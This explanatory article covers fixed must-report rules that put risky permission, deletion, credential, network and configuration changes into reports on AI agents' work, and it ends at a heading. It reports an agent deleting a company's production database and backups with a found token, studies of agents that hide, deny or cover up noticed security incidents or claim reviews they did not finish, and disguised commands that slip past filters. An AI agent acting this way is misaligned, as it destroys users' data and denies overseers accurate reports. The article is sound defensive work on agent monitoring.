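# Fixed rules that mark permission, deletion and configuration changes as must-report before an AI agent's work is summarized

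## Why a dangerous change can vanish from a summary of an agent's work

A must-report rule is a fixed rule that requires any summary of an AI agent's work to include certain changes the agent made to a computer system, such as granting a permission or deleting a backup. An agent can make thousands of changes in one task, and the person who set the task usually reads a short report instead of the full log. The rules ensure that this report includes the few changes that could do lasting damage, however much it condenses the rest.

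An incident from April 2026 shows how small a dangerous change can look. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single "volumeDelete" request. The whole thing took nine seconds. The volume held both the live production database and its backups, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

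The next morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he did not know whether Railway could recover anything. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He mentions off-site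 "disaster backups" but does not say explicitly whether the restored copy came from them.

People learned of this deletion without a summary. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and the loss of a live database is usually obvious. If the same request had deleted a volume that held only old snapshots, every service would have kept running, and nobody would have noticed the loss until someone tried to restore a snapshot. The two deletions look much the same in a log, where each is a single entry no longer than the entry for a renamed file.

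### Agents, change records and summaries

OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, describe a cycle in which the model reasons about the task, selects an action, runs a tool, observes the result and repeats until the task is complete. Many of these tool uses, known as tool calls, only read something, such as a file or a test result, but others create, change or delete something.

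Most serious computing platforms keep an audit log, which NIST's *audit log* entry defines as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations they performed. A change record is an entry in such a log showing that someone created, altered or deleted something, with the time and the values involved. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* gives an example from Amazon's cloud platform, in which a user named Mary_Major switches on logging for a trail named myTrail, and the entry identifies her account and the access key she used. These logs contain both reads and changes, but the two are not hard to separate. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, one field appears in the entries for actions that create, update or delete.

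The platform writes the audit log, but the report that a person reads usually comes from the agent itself or from a summarizer, a language model that condenses the change records into a short text. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) observes that this report becomes the main account of what has changed, and that developers and other agents use it to decide what to do next. However, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents left required files unread, between 59% and 96% of their reports, depending on the model, were misleading about it.

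Even an honest summary of a long run has to leave things out. Most runs are short enough for a person to read every tool call. Liu and colleagues studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding agent, from the first week of June 2026, and the median session had 13 tool calls. But the mean was 43.6, and one session in ten had more than 111. Some experiments run far longer. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes one at Cursor in which many agents working together on a web browser made ten million tool calls in a week without human intervention. Change records can also outnumber tool calls, since one command can empty a whole directory. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a deletion on that scale, allegedly caused by Anthropic's Claude Code.

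If a run produces 5,000 change records and its summary has 20 lines, each line has to cover 250 records on average, so the summarizer must either drop records or merge them. Merging is riskier because the resulting line can be true but misleading. "Updated network settings on 40 services" is accurate even if 39 of the updates were trivial and the other one opened a database to the internet. Grouping favours frequent changes, so a dangerous change that happened only once can go unmentioned.

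### Five classes of change

The rules cover five classes of change. Much of the reasoning for choosing them appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

- Permissions: an excessive grant breaks nothing on the day, and an attacker who later takes over the account inherits all of it.
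- Deletion of data and backups: once the last copy has gone, no later correction brings it back, and a missing backup can stay unnoticed until someone needs it.
- Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens): anyone who holds a copy can act under a trusted identity, and replacing the key does not reverse what they have already done with it.
- Firewall and network access: one loosened rule can connect systems that were separate, so that an intruder in one of them can move on to its neighbours.
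- Configuration: a bad setting often does its damage later and somewhere else, as when an agent with orders to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

In practice, the classes overlap. The PocketOS deletion depended on a credential that was stored in a file and had far more permission than its purpose required. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Because a person had created the token, not the agent, a rule that covered only the agent's own changes would have had nothing to mark until the deletion.

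Fixed lists of changes that must be reported are older than AI agents. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes a benchmark for securing Amazon's cloud, and AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon CloudWatch* turns parts of it into automatic checks. One check looks for an alarm on changes to access policies, which helps keep the controls on who may do what intact. Another looks for an alarm on changes to the audit log's settings, so that activity in the account stays visible. The benchmark's list, in a copy hosted by the software vendor Cloudaware, also calls for alarms on the disabling or scheduled deletion of encryption keys, on changes to security groups (Amazon's firewalls), and on changes to the access policies of storage buckets. These alarms notify someone of a change but don't block it. AWS rates a missing alarm as a low-severity finding, so the benchmark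 doesn't prove that such changes are emergencies, but it does show that security engineers have long thought each one worth reporting.

### Tags, and how to score them

A must-report tag on a change record means that the summary must include that change. Fixed rules determine which records get the tag. The program that applies them, the tagger, is deterministic. It uses no model judgment, and the same record always gets the same result. Salience is how much a piece of information deserves a place in the summary. The summarizer normally estimates salience as it writes, but a tagged change is already required in the summary before the summarizer starts.

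Three measures describe how well a tagger works. Recall is the share of dangerous changes that it tags, and those it doesn't tag are misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of tagged changes that are dangerous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that it tags.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a tagger can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a run leaves 10,000 change records, of which 10 are dangerous, and the tagger marks 100 records, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Recall is 90%, and the false positive rate is only about 0.9% (91 out of 9,990). But precision is 9%, so 91 of the 100 records the reader has to check are harmless. This happens because harmless changes are so much more common that even a tiny fraction of them outnumbers the dangerous ones.

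### Blocking, approving and reporting

A rule that recognizes a dangerous change can block it, hold it for approval or report it, and debates about agent safety often confuse these responses. Railway's Guardrails feature blocks changes by letting administrators disable certain actions, at present two ways of exposing a service to the public internet, for everyone who is not an administrator. Approval holds a change until a person agrees to it. Railway does this with staged changes, which are collected in a list of differences and take effect only when someone presses deploy. Crane also asked for approval on deletions, in a form that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a human. Reporting lets the change run and shows it to a reader afterwards, as the CIS alarms and must-report tags do.

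Reporting the deletion would not by itself have prevented PocketOS's lost weekend. At the time, a deletion requested through Railway's API ran immediately and had no undo, while the same deletion in the dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. Railway has since extended the grace period to API deletions, so a report that evening would now leave more than a day to reverse the deletion. A report is more useful when there is more time to act on it. For a permission grant, that can be a long time, because the grant does no harm until someone misuses it.

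Must-report rules also cover changes that a block would let through. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with broad write access that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A must-report tag on log deletion would have shown the deletion to a reader, provided the tagger worked from a record the agent could not also delete.

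Mistakes also differ in how much they disrupt work. A needless report takes a reader a few seconds, while a needless block stops work and a needless request for approval stops it until somebody answers. Lin's experiment gives some idea of the disruption at scale. When every saved batch of code had to be fully correct, one small error could bring everything to a halt, and a central checkpoint for hundreds of agents became such a bottleneck that the team removed it. Those checks were for code quality, not safety, but safety checks create queues in the same way.

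Most measurements of fixed rules come from systems that block an action or ask for approval before it runs, so not all of their findings apply equally to reporting. Recall measured in such a system carries over as long as the rule has the same information. Findings that a rule raises too many false alarms carry over less easily, because an alarm rate that would make a blocking system unusable might add only a few lines to a summary. False alarms in summaries still use up readers' attention, but more slowly.

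### A list or a judgment

The PocketOS deletion also shows why it is hard to decide who or what should choose the contents of a summary. A fixed rule on "volumeDelete" would tag every such request, whether the volume held a company's reservations or an afternoon's test data. A language model could use context to tell the two apart and leave out the deletion of test data, but only if it had the context right. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, but a summarizer working from the same wrong assumption might well have listed the deletion as housekeeping or omitted it.

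Telling the model to be careful may not be enough. Crane's project already had safety rules in the agent's instructions, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. An instruction to mention every deletion would be the same kind of safeguard. A fixed list tags changes without relying on the model to follow instructions, but it includes only the changes its writers thought of in advance. Should a fixed list or a language model's judgment decide what the reader must see?

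## How a rule-based tagger works, step by step

Companies used fixed rules to screen risky changes before AI agents began making such changes. In large data centres, engineers type thousands of commands a day to configure and repair servers, and one wrong command can take a service down. Companies therefore often send these commands through a bastion host, a gateway machine that checks each one before the target server runs it. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which experts write if-then rules based on their experience and records of past commands, and the gateway compares every command with those rules.

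The version they studied, at Huawei, sorts commands into three classes. Commands that only read, or that change little, are SAFE. Commands that may do irreversible damage are RISKY and need extra privileges. Commands that are certain to do such damage are BLOCKED, and nobody may run them. Small differences decide a command's class. For example, `rm` followed by the name of one log file deletes that file, while `rm -rf /bin/*` deletes the system's basic programs. Experts review the logged decisions from time to time and correct the rules.

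A must-report tagger applies the same kind of rule to an AI agent's changes, but it runs after the change and affects only what the reader sees.

### Collecting records that the agent does not write

The tagger starts from the platform's audit log rather than the agent's own list of what it did, because the rules can't match a step that the agent left out or misdescribed.

AgentTrust, an open-source program (Yang, 2026), compares each agent action with fixed rules before the action runs. It sits in the same process as the software that runs the agent, and Yang concedes that malicious software could avoid calling it. A cloud host's audit log doesn't depend on the agent's software in this way, since the host writes the entry when it carries out the request.

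But audit logs also have gaps. An AWS account can be set to exclude all events from Amazon's key-management service from its log, though an account with this setting fails AWS's check for key-deletion alarms. Writes to individual files in storage buckets are another gap. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L2* (2026), a security software vendor's listing of CIS benchmark items, includes a recommendation to turn on logging for them. Without this logging, an agent can delete a file from a bucket without leaving a log entry.

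The tagger also needs rules about the log itself. The CIS benchmark's filter for changes to Amazon's log covers five operations, including "StopLogging" and "DeleteTrail". If an agent turns logging off, the record of that request may be the last one the tagger gets, so it must reach the reader. The benchmark also recommends log file validation, which lets someone check later whether anyone has altered the stored log.

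### Putting every record into the same form

Platforms log changes in different formats, so a program first rewrites each record into common fields: an identifier, the time, the actor, the operation, the target, the old value and the new value. Here is an invented record in that form:

- Record: 2968
- Actor: deploy-agent
- Operation: AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress (Amazon's name for allowing incoming traffic through a firewall)
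- Target: security group "db-main"
- Old value: port 5432 closed
- New value: port 5432 open to 0.0.0.0/0, which means every address on the internet

Two of these fields are harder to fill than they look. One is the actor, which is clear only if the agent has its own account. At PocketOS the agent used a token that Crane had created, and a log that identifies callers by token cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of anyone else using the same token. With such a log, a tagger has to include every change made during the run, whoever made it.

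The old value is often missing because an audit entry mostly describes a request, which contains the new setting but not the one it replaces. The tagger then has to find the old value in an earlier copy of the configuration. This is worth doing because the old value shows whether "Backup retention: 0 days" is an alarming change from 7 days that morning or a setting that hasn't changed.

Typed commands are harder to check because the same deletion can be written in many ways. Yang's example is `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the name of the delete command in a variable and runs it from there. A rule that looks for `rm -rf` would miss it. AgentTrust applies nine kinds of text rewriting to expose such disguises, tests every resulting version against the rules and keeps the worst result, so an extra rewrite can never hide a danger. Without the rewriting, the share of dangerous commands that AgentTrust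 failed to block rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Yang measured this on 630 test cases, about 95 of them deliberately disguised, so the effect on ordinary work is probably smaller.

Reporting after the agent acts avoids much of this problem, because the cloud host logs the operation it performed, no matter how the agent wrote the request. Disguised commands are still a problem on servers where the command text is the only record.

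### Matching the operation name

The simplest rule compares the operation with a list of names. The CIS filter for permission changes works this way, and Tenable reproduces it in full. Part of it reads:

`($.eventName=AttachRolePolicy)||($.eventName=DetachRolePolicy)||($.eventName=AttachUserPolicy)`

"$.eventName" is the field that holds the operation's name, and "||" means "or". The full filter has 16 names, which cover creating and deleting policies (documents that list what an account may do) and their versions, writing policies directly onto users, groups and roles, and attaching or detaching existing policies. AWS recommends a slightly stricter version that also requires the event to come from IAM, Amazon's permission service.

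The filter ignores values, so attaching a read-only policy and attaching one with full administrator rights produce the same match. It also matches removals, which is sensible because removing a policy that contains prohibitions can widen access.

CIS has kept this recommendation through many revisions of the benchmark. Cloudaware traces it back to version 1.2.0, and Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L1* (2026) lists it as item 5.4 of version 7.0.0. The way auditors confirm that the alarm exists has changed, however. Cloudaware lists the item as "Automated" in version 1.5.0 and "Manual" from 2.0.0 on. AWS checks it automatically for versions 1.2.0 and 1.4.0 but leaves it to a person for 3.0.0 and 5.0.0.

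The wording of the recommendation suggests why the automatic check was dropped. Cloudaware's *5.4 Ensure IAM policy changes are monitored (Manual)* gives the version 6.0.0 wording, under which customers may send the log to an outside monitoring product instead of Amazon's own. If they do, a program that looks for a filter inside Amazon's product would not find one. The filter itself remained after the automatic check was dropped, and Tenable still includes it in the instructions for version 4.0.1.

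A CIS alarm is less specific than a must-report tag. The filter counts matching log entries, and the alarm goes off when the count for a five-minute window reaches one. Ten permission changes in the same window would set off one alarm, and somebody would have to search the log to find all ten. A tagger marks each matching record, so the reader gets the account, the target and the values.

The monitoring items in version 7.0.0 of the benchmark also don't cover deleting a snapshot, creating an access key or shortening the time that backups are kept, all of which an agent's reader would want to know about. An organization has to add those rules itself. The first two are easy to add because "DeleteSnapshot" and "CreateAccessKey" are operation names and can go straight into a filter of the same form.

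### Rules that carry a severity

AgentTrust's rules hold more information than a bare list of names, which gives every match the same weight. Each rule has an identifier, a name, a description, the types of action it applies to, a text pattern, a risk level, a verdict and some free-form labels. The risk levels are none, low, medium, high and critical. The verdicts are allow, warn, block and review, where review means that a person or a second policy must decide. For example, rule SH-003 matches `chmod 777`, a command that lets every user of a machine read, change and run a file. Its risk level is high and its verdict is block. The standard set has 170 rules. When several rules match the same action, AgentTrust takes the highest risk level and the most severe verdict.

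To use such a rule for reporting, one would keep everything except the verdict, which becomes "must report".

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a checker for typed commands, adds up evidence instead of taking the worst match. It sorts commands into nine classes, mostly by their first word, and gives each class a weight between 0 and 1. A tenth weight is for commands it does not recognize.

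| Class of command | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Write to local files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Fetch from or send to the network | 0.40 | `curl`, `wget`, `scp` |
| Start another program or script | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Write to sensitive places | 0.70 | writes to `/etc/` or `/boot/` |
| Change privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod`, `chown` |
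| Install something that keeps running | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl` |
| Use up the machine's resources | 0.85 | a program that copies itself endlessly |
| Destroy data | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs`, `shred` |
| Unknown | 0.35 | anything not in the word list |

The class weight is one of four terms in the final score:

score = 0.30 × class + 0.30 × path + 0.30 × pattern + 0.10 × structure

The path term measures how sensitive the affected files are. The pattern term comes from a bank of 139 rules for known dangerous commands, and rules from a public catalogue of attacks count for more than handwritten ones. The structure term covers risky ways of combining commands, such as feeding downloaded text straight into a program that executes it. In the default mode, CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, refuses one that scores 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. It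 sends some of the warnings to a language model. In the paper's main test, CARE and the model together flagged fewer than 1% of harmless commands.

For must-report tags, taking the worst match is better than adding up scores, because with a sum, one piece of evidence may not be enough. A command that only fetches something from the network contributes 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and stays under the warning threshold unless another term adds to it. That is reasonable for a program that stops people's work, but one match with a must-report rule should be enough to set the tag. Any score should affect only the order in which the changes appear.

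The two command checkers and the CIS filters together supply real rules for each of the five classes of change.

| Class of change | Operations in the CIS filters, from AWS | Rules on typed commands, from Yang or Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | AttachRolePolicy, PutUserPolicy | `chmod 777`; granting all rights on a database |
| Deletion of data and backups | ScheduleKeyDeletion, DeleteBucketReplication | `rm -rf`, `mkfs`, `shred` |
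| Credentials | none for new access keys | exporting an API key; any access to a file of cloud passwords |
| Firewall and network access | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, CreateSecurityGroup | making a service listen on every network address |
| Configuration | StopLogging, StopConfigurationRecorder | changing a system file; adding a scheduled job |

Scheduling an encryption key for deletion belongs with the deletions because nobody can read the data once its key is deleted. "DeleteBucketReplication" stops Amazon from copying a bucket's files to a second bucket, so it removes a backup without deleting any file.

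Several of the credential rules match reading a secret, which is not a change. A tagger that discards all reads at the start will never apply those rules, so an organization that wants to know when an agent opens a password file has to exempt such reads from that first filter.

### Looking up the target

The tagger looks up the operation's target in an inventory that lists whether each resource belongs to production or testing, and whether it holds a backup or a scratch file. This lookup is necessary because an operation's name alone doesn't distinguish the PocketOS deletion from a deletion of test data.

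CARE does this for files. It sorts paths by sensitivity and scores reading and writing differently. Reading a file of general system settings such as `/etc/os-release` has a path score of 0.10, which adds only 0.03 to the total. Adding a line to `/etc/profile`, a file of commands that run when users log in, has a path score of 0.70 and adds 0.21, enough for a warning even if no other term contributes. Whether read or written, files in the agent's working folder score 0 and files containing secrets score at least 0.85, since an attacker can use a password just by reading it.

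CARE looks at the files before the command runs. A tagger that runs afterwards can't look up what the agent deleted, so it needs an inventory from before the run. It also needs the inventory for symbolic links, which are names that point to a file somewhere else. CARE follows a link to the real file, but the agent may have removed the link before a later tagger runs.

The agent must not be able to edit the inventory either. Cloud inventories often rely on labels such as "environment: test" that anyone with write access can change. If an agent relabelled a production volume as test, by mistake or otherwise, deleting that volume later would look harmless. To guard against this, the tagger can use the labels as they stood before the run, or mark every label change as must-report. If a target is missing from the inventory, the cautious choice is to treat it as production.

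The designer also has to decide whether the lookup sets the severity of a change, so that production deletions come first in the report, or cancels the tag for anything in a test environment. Cancelling shortens the list, but a single wrong inventory entry can then hide a production deletion. Like the PocketOS agent, the tagger would mistake production for staging, and it would repeat the mistake every time it used that entry.

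### Assigning class and severity

The rule that matched usually supplies the class. Severity can also depend on the target, and Yang provides a written procedure for assigning it, which he used to label the AgentTrust test cases. The first step is to check whether anyone can undo the action without outside help, such as a backup. If not, the risk is at least high. The risk then goes up one level for each step in scope, from the project's own files to the user's files, to the whole system, to the outside world. It goes up another level if the action involves credentials. An action that sends a credential to an outside party always gets the verdict "block".

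This works well for deletions, because a deleted snapshot cannot come back without another copy and so rates at least high wherever it was. It works less well for permissions. Anyone with the right access can detach an administrator policy in seconds, so by the first test the change is reversible and has no minimum level. But someone may have used those rights in the meantime to do things that can't be reversed. A must-report rule set should therefore give permission grants their own minimum severity.

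People also disagree more about how severe an action is than about whether it is dangerous. AgentTrust gave the wrong risk level in 73 of 300 test cases, and about 35 of those errors were between high and critical, a boundary that Yang calls subjective even for human annotators. That is a good reason to use severity to sort the list rather than to decide what goes on it.

### Taking tagged records past the summarizer

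The untagged records then go to the summarizer, which can condense them freely. The tagged records go straight into the report through a template, a fixed line with blanks for the actor, operation, target and values. The summarizer may receive a copy of the tagged records for context, but it cannot edit the template's lines. If it could, it might shorten "port 5432 open to every address on the internet" to "adjusted database networking".

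AgentTrust's reports use a similar safeguard. Their data format requires fields for the rules that fired, the risks found and any alerts about sequences of actions. All three output formats (for the screen, for other programs and for documents) show the same fields.

The template should copy records unchanged, except for any new password or key they contain. It should leave out the secret and print only its identifier, because a report can end up in an inbox or a chat channel. It should also put quotation marks around any name the agent chose. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a storage bucket called "approved by security" for a comment on the change.

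### Checking that nothing dropped out

The last stage is a completeness check. A program searches the finished report for the identifier of every tagged record. If one is missing, the program adds the record or holds the report back. The check has to run on the text the reader will receive, because a later step that translates the report or shortens it for a phone notification could easily drop a line.

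The check confirms only that an identifier is present, so a line reading "record 2968: routine maintenance" would pass. The lines therefore have to come from the template rather than the summarizer.

The check can also pass if the tagger crashes before it tags anything, because there are then no tagged records that could be missing from the report. AgentTrust handles the same problem by returning the verdict "review", never "allow", after any internal error. Yang wrote tests to make sure that later versions of the program keep this behaviour. Similarly, a tagger can tag every record that it fails to process. It can also print its totals in the report, so that a reader who knows the agent worked all night will be suspicious of "0 records collected".

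These steps guarantee that every tagged change is reported, but not that every dangerous change is. To guarantee the latter, the rules would have to tag every dangerous change, which means a recall of 100%. At any lower recall, the dangerous changes that the rules miss reach the reader only if the summarizer happens to include them.

Even the weaker guarantee holds only if the log contains the change and the programs work as intended. An engineer can test both conditions in advance, for example by making a harmless change that a rule should tag and confirming that it appears in the report.

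### Choosing a default for records that match no rule

Most records in a long run match no rule, so the tagger needs a default for them. Notaro and colleagues describe the difficulty of choosing one for a gateway that screens human operators' commands. Blocking every command that no rule covers may stop an engineer in the middle of an emergency repair, but allowing them all may let a dangerous one through.

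AgentTrust allows commands by default, and its tests check that everyday commands such as `git status` still pass. Users who want stricter checks can change the default to review. CARE gives unknown commands a weight of 0.35. With no other evidence, such a command scores 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The default mode allows it because the score is below the warning line of 0.15, but strict mode gives a warning because its line is 0.10. An unknown command that writes its output into a system folder scores 0.105 + 0.21 = 0.315. The default mode gives a warning for this command, while strict mode refuses it because its refusal line is 0.20.

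The tagger can either tag records that match no rule or leave them to the summarizer. Tagging them all would make the report about as long as the log. But cloud companies keep adding operations, and if the tagger left all unmatched records to the summarizer, a new way to delete backups would go untagged until somebody wrote a rule for it.

A second list avoids this problem. One list holds the must-report operations, and the other holds operations that somebody has reviewed and judged routine. The tagger tags any operation on neither list until a person has classified it. The extra work is manageable because even a long run tends to repeat the same few kinds of operation, so few will be new. However, somebody has to maintain both lists. Notaro and colleagues warn that this kind of review is tedious and prone to error, since nearly all the commands the experts review are harmless.

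### An invented run with 4,000 changes

The following example is invented, although the operation names are Amazon's real ones. An agent spends a night moving a company's order system to a new database version and leaves 4,000 change records. Five of the changes are dangerous:

- it attached an administrator policy to a role
- it deleted a snapshot of the orders database
- it created an access key
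- it opened a database port to the whole internet
- it cut backup retention from 7 days to 0

The company uses the CIS filters and has added rules for "DeleteSnapshot" and "CreateAccessKey". All of its rules match operation names. They tag the first four dangerous changes and 36 routine ones, for a total of 40 tags. Recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The false positive rate is 36 out of 3,995, or about 0.9%.

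The inventory lookup then sets the severity, which is high for production and medium for testing. Of the 36 routine changes, 6 were in production, so 10 of the 40 tagged changes rate high. The report opens with the must-report list, of which this is an excerpt:

| Record | Severity | Operation | Target | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0371 | High | AttachRolePolicy | role "deploy-bot" | no administrator policy | AdministratorAccess |
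| 0902 | High | DetachRolePolicy | role "old-importer" | LogReader | none |
| 1204 | High | DeleteSnapshot | "orders-march" | 240 GB | deleted |
| 2250 | High | CreateAccessKey | user "ci-runner" | 1 key | 2 keys |
| 2968 | High | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress | group "db-main" | port 5432 closed | port 5432 open to 0.0.0.0/0 |
| 0518 | Medium | DeleteSnapshot | "scratch-17" | 2 GB | deleted |
| 0733 | Medium | CreateSecurityGroup | group "test-web" | none | created |

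The other 33 tagged changes follow in the same form. Below them comes the summarizer's account of the 3,960 untagged records, and then the result of the completeness check:

> The agent updated 186 database settings for the move to the new version, renamed 2,900 log files to match the new naming scheme, and rebuilt the test environment (874 changes). Of the 4,000 records collected, 40 were tagged. All 40 were printed, and none were missing.

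Every statement in this report is true, and the report passed the completeness check. It has 36 needless lines, but it lists the open port with its number and new value. The cut in backup retention is one of the 186 database settings. The rules did not mark it because Amazon logs it as "ModifyDBInstance", the same operation as any other change to a database's settings, and only the new value shows the danger. A second list would not have helped, since anyone sorting operations into must-report and routine would probably have called that one routine.

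Without the company's two additions, the rules would have tagged only two of the five dangerous changes, a recall of 40%, because the CIS filters contain "AttachRolePolicy" and "AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress" but not "DeleteSnapshot" or "CreateAccessKey".

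## The case for fixed rules: what model-written reports leave out

The tagger in the invented run missed the cut in backup retention, but every change that it did tag reached the reader with its target and its new value. People who favour fixed rules argue that nobody can count on even this much when a language model chooses the contents of the report. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

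1. Some classes of change can do so much damage that a report should always include them.
2. People can list these classes in advance.
3. A model-written report sometimes leaves them out.
4. A fixed rule gives the same result on every run, people can read and test it, and the wording of the records does not sway it.
5. So the list should decide what the reader must see.

The first premise rests on the fact that a needless line takes seconds to read, while a missing one can hide the loss of a backup until somebody needs it. The premise can hold even if not every permission grant is dangerous, as long as enough are to justify having a person, rather than a model, sort the dangerous grants from the harmless ones.

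Security engineers have acted on the second premise for years. The CIS list of changes that should raise an alarm is older than AI agents. The argument holds even if no list can be complete, as long as the list covers some of the changes worth reporting.

The third premise is about how models behave, so it needs evidence. *AgentSpy* (2026), which describes a system for observing agents on a user's machine, gives a reason to expect omissions. The user sees the result and the agent's own log of its steps, but neither shows what the programs that the agent ran actually did. Several other 2026 studies compared agents' reports, descriptions or summaries with separate evidence of what happened.

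### Incidents that agents noticed and did not report

The closest of these to a must-report change is an experiment by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. Python programs use ready-made code from files called modules, and Python may search the working folder for a module before searching its standard library. In module shadowing, an attacker leaves a file in that folder with the same name as a standard module, and Python runs it instead.

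The researchers planted such a file in an agent's folder and gave the agent a one-sentence data-processing task. When the file ran, it wrote a marker to the disk, then passed control to the real module so the task continued normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file created, changed, deleted or renamed. The researchers tested 15 models six times each.

The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agent mentioned the security issue in 13 of the 62 final reports. In 3 of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The reader therefore got a true warning in at most 10 of the 62 trials, or 16%.

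Failure to notice the problem explains only some of these omissions. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent had written in its working text that something looked risky, so in at least 33 trials the agent noticed a problem but left it out of the report. In 10 trials the agent also deleted or overwrote the marker, so a person who inspected the folder afterwards could have missed the incident too.

The experiment was small, with one simple agent program and three trials per model in each of two conditions. The prompt was a single sentence about data processing and didn't ask agents to report anything suspicious, so the results show only what agents leave out by default.

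*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents often identified security flaws in their own code when asked to review it. But only two models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, ever warned of such a flaw in their final response before anyone asked, and they did so for a small fraction of their flawed code.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the source of the earlier figures on unread files, tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether to release a payments service. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, making 1,140 runs in total. The files always fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

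A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that they had left files unread. Stronger models were no more honest about skipped files than weaker ones from the same company.

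Must-report rules would not have helped here, because an agent leaves no change record for a file it never opened. The study gives more reason to distrust agents' reports in general than to adopt fixed rules. Its rates also come from demanding tasks, with large file sets and evidence spread across them. The researchers designed the tasks this way partly because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour.

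One of its results bears more directly on summaries. Each task contained one to four planted defects. When every line needed to identify a defect had appeared in the agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time and left it out about one time in six. The omissions may include both defects the agent didn't recognize and defects it recognized but didn't mention. A summarizer might do considerably better with permission grants, because recognizing one in a change record is easier than spotting a flaw spread over several files.

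### Descriptions of everyday code changes

Serious mismatches look much rarer in everyday programming. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of code changes to a project, with a written description for the people who review it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 requests from five coding agents. They scored how well each description matched its code:

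score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second term checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The third checks whether the language fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A total below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true rate may be higher, because the score caught only 54.8% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample of 600. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, the fault that must-report rules address.

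Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found a more favourable result in requests from the same public dataset. They compared 24,014 requests from agents with 5,081 from people, using four measures of similarity between description and code. The agents' descriptions averaged slightly higher on all four, with 0.936 against 0.929 for people on one measure of similarity in meaning. This counts against any claim that agents usually misdescribe their code changes. The study also provides a human baseline, which the other studies lack.

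However, a similarity score is a poor measure of a single omission. A description that covers 40 changed files but leaves out the one line that opens a port will score almost as well as a complete description. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged requests, which are those that a project had accepted. Gong and colleagues found that projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched requests and 80.0% of the rest, so a sample of merged requests excludes many of the worst descriptions.

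### Summaries that misstate permissions

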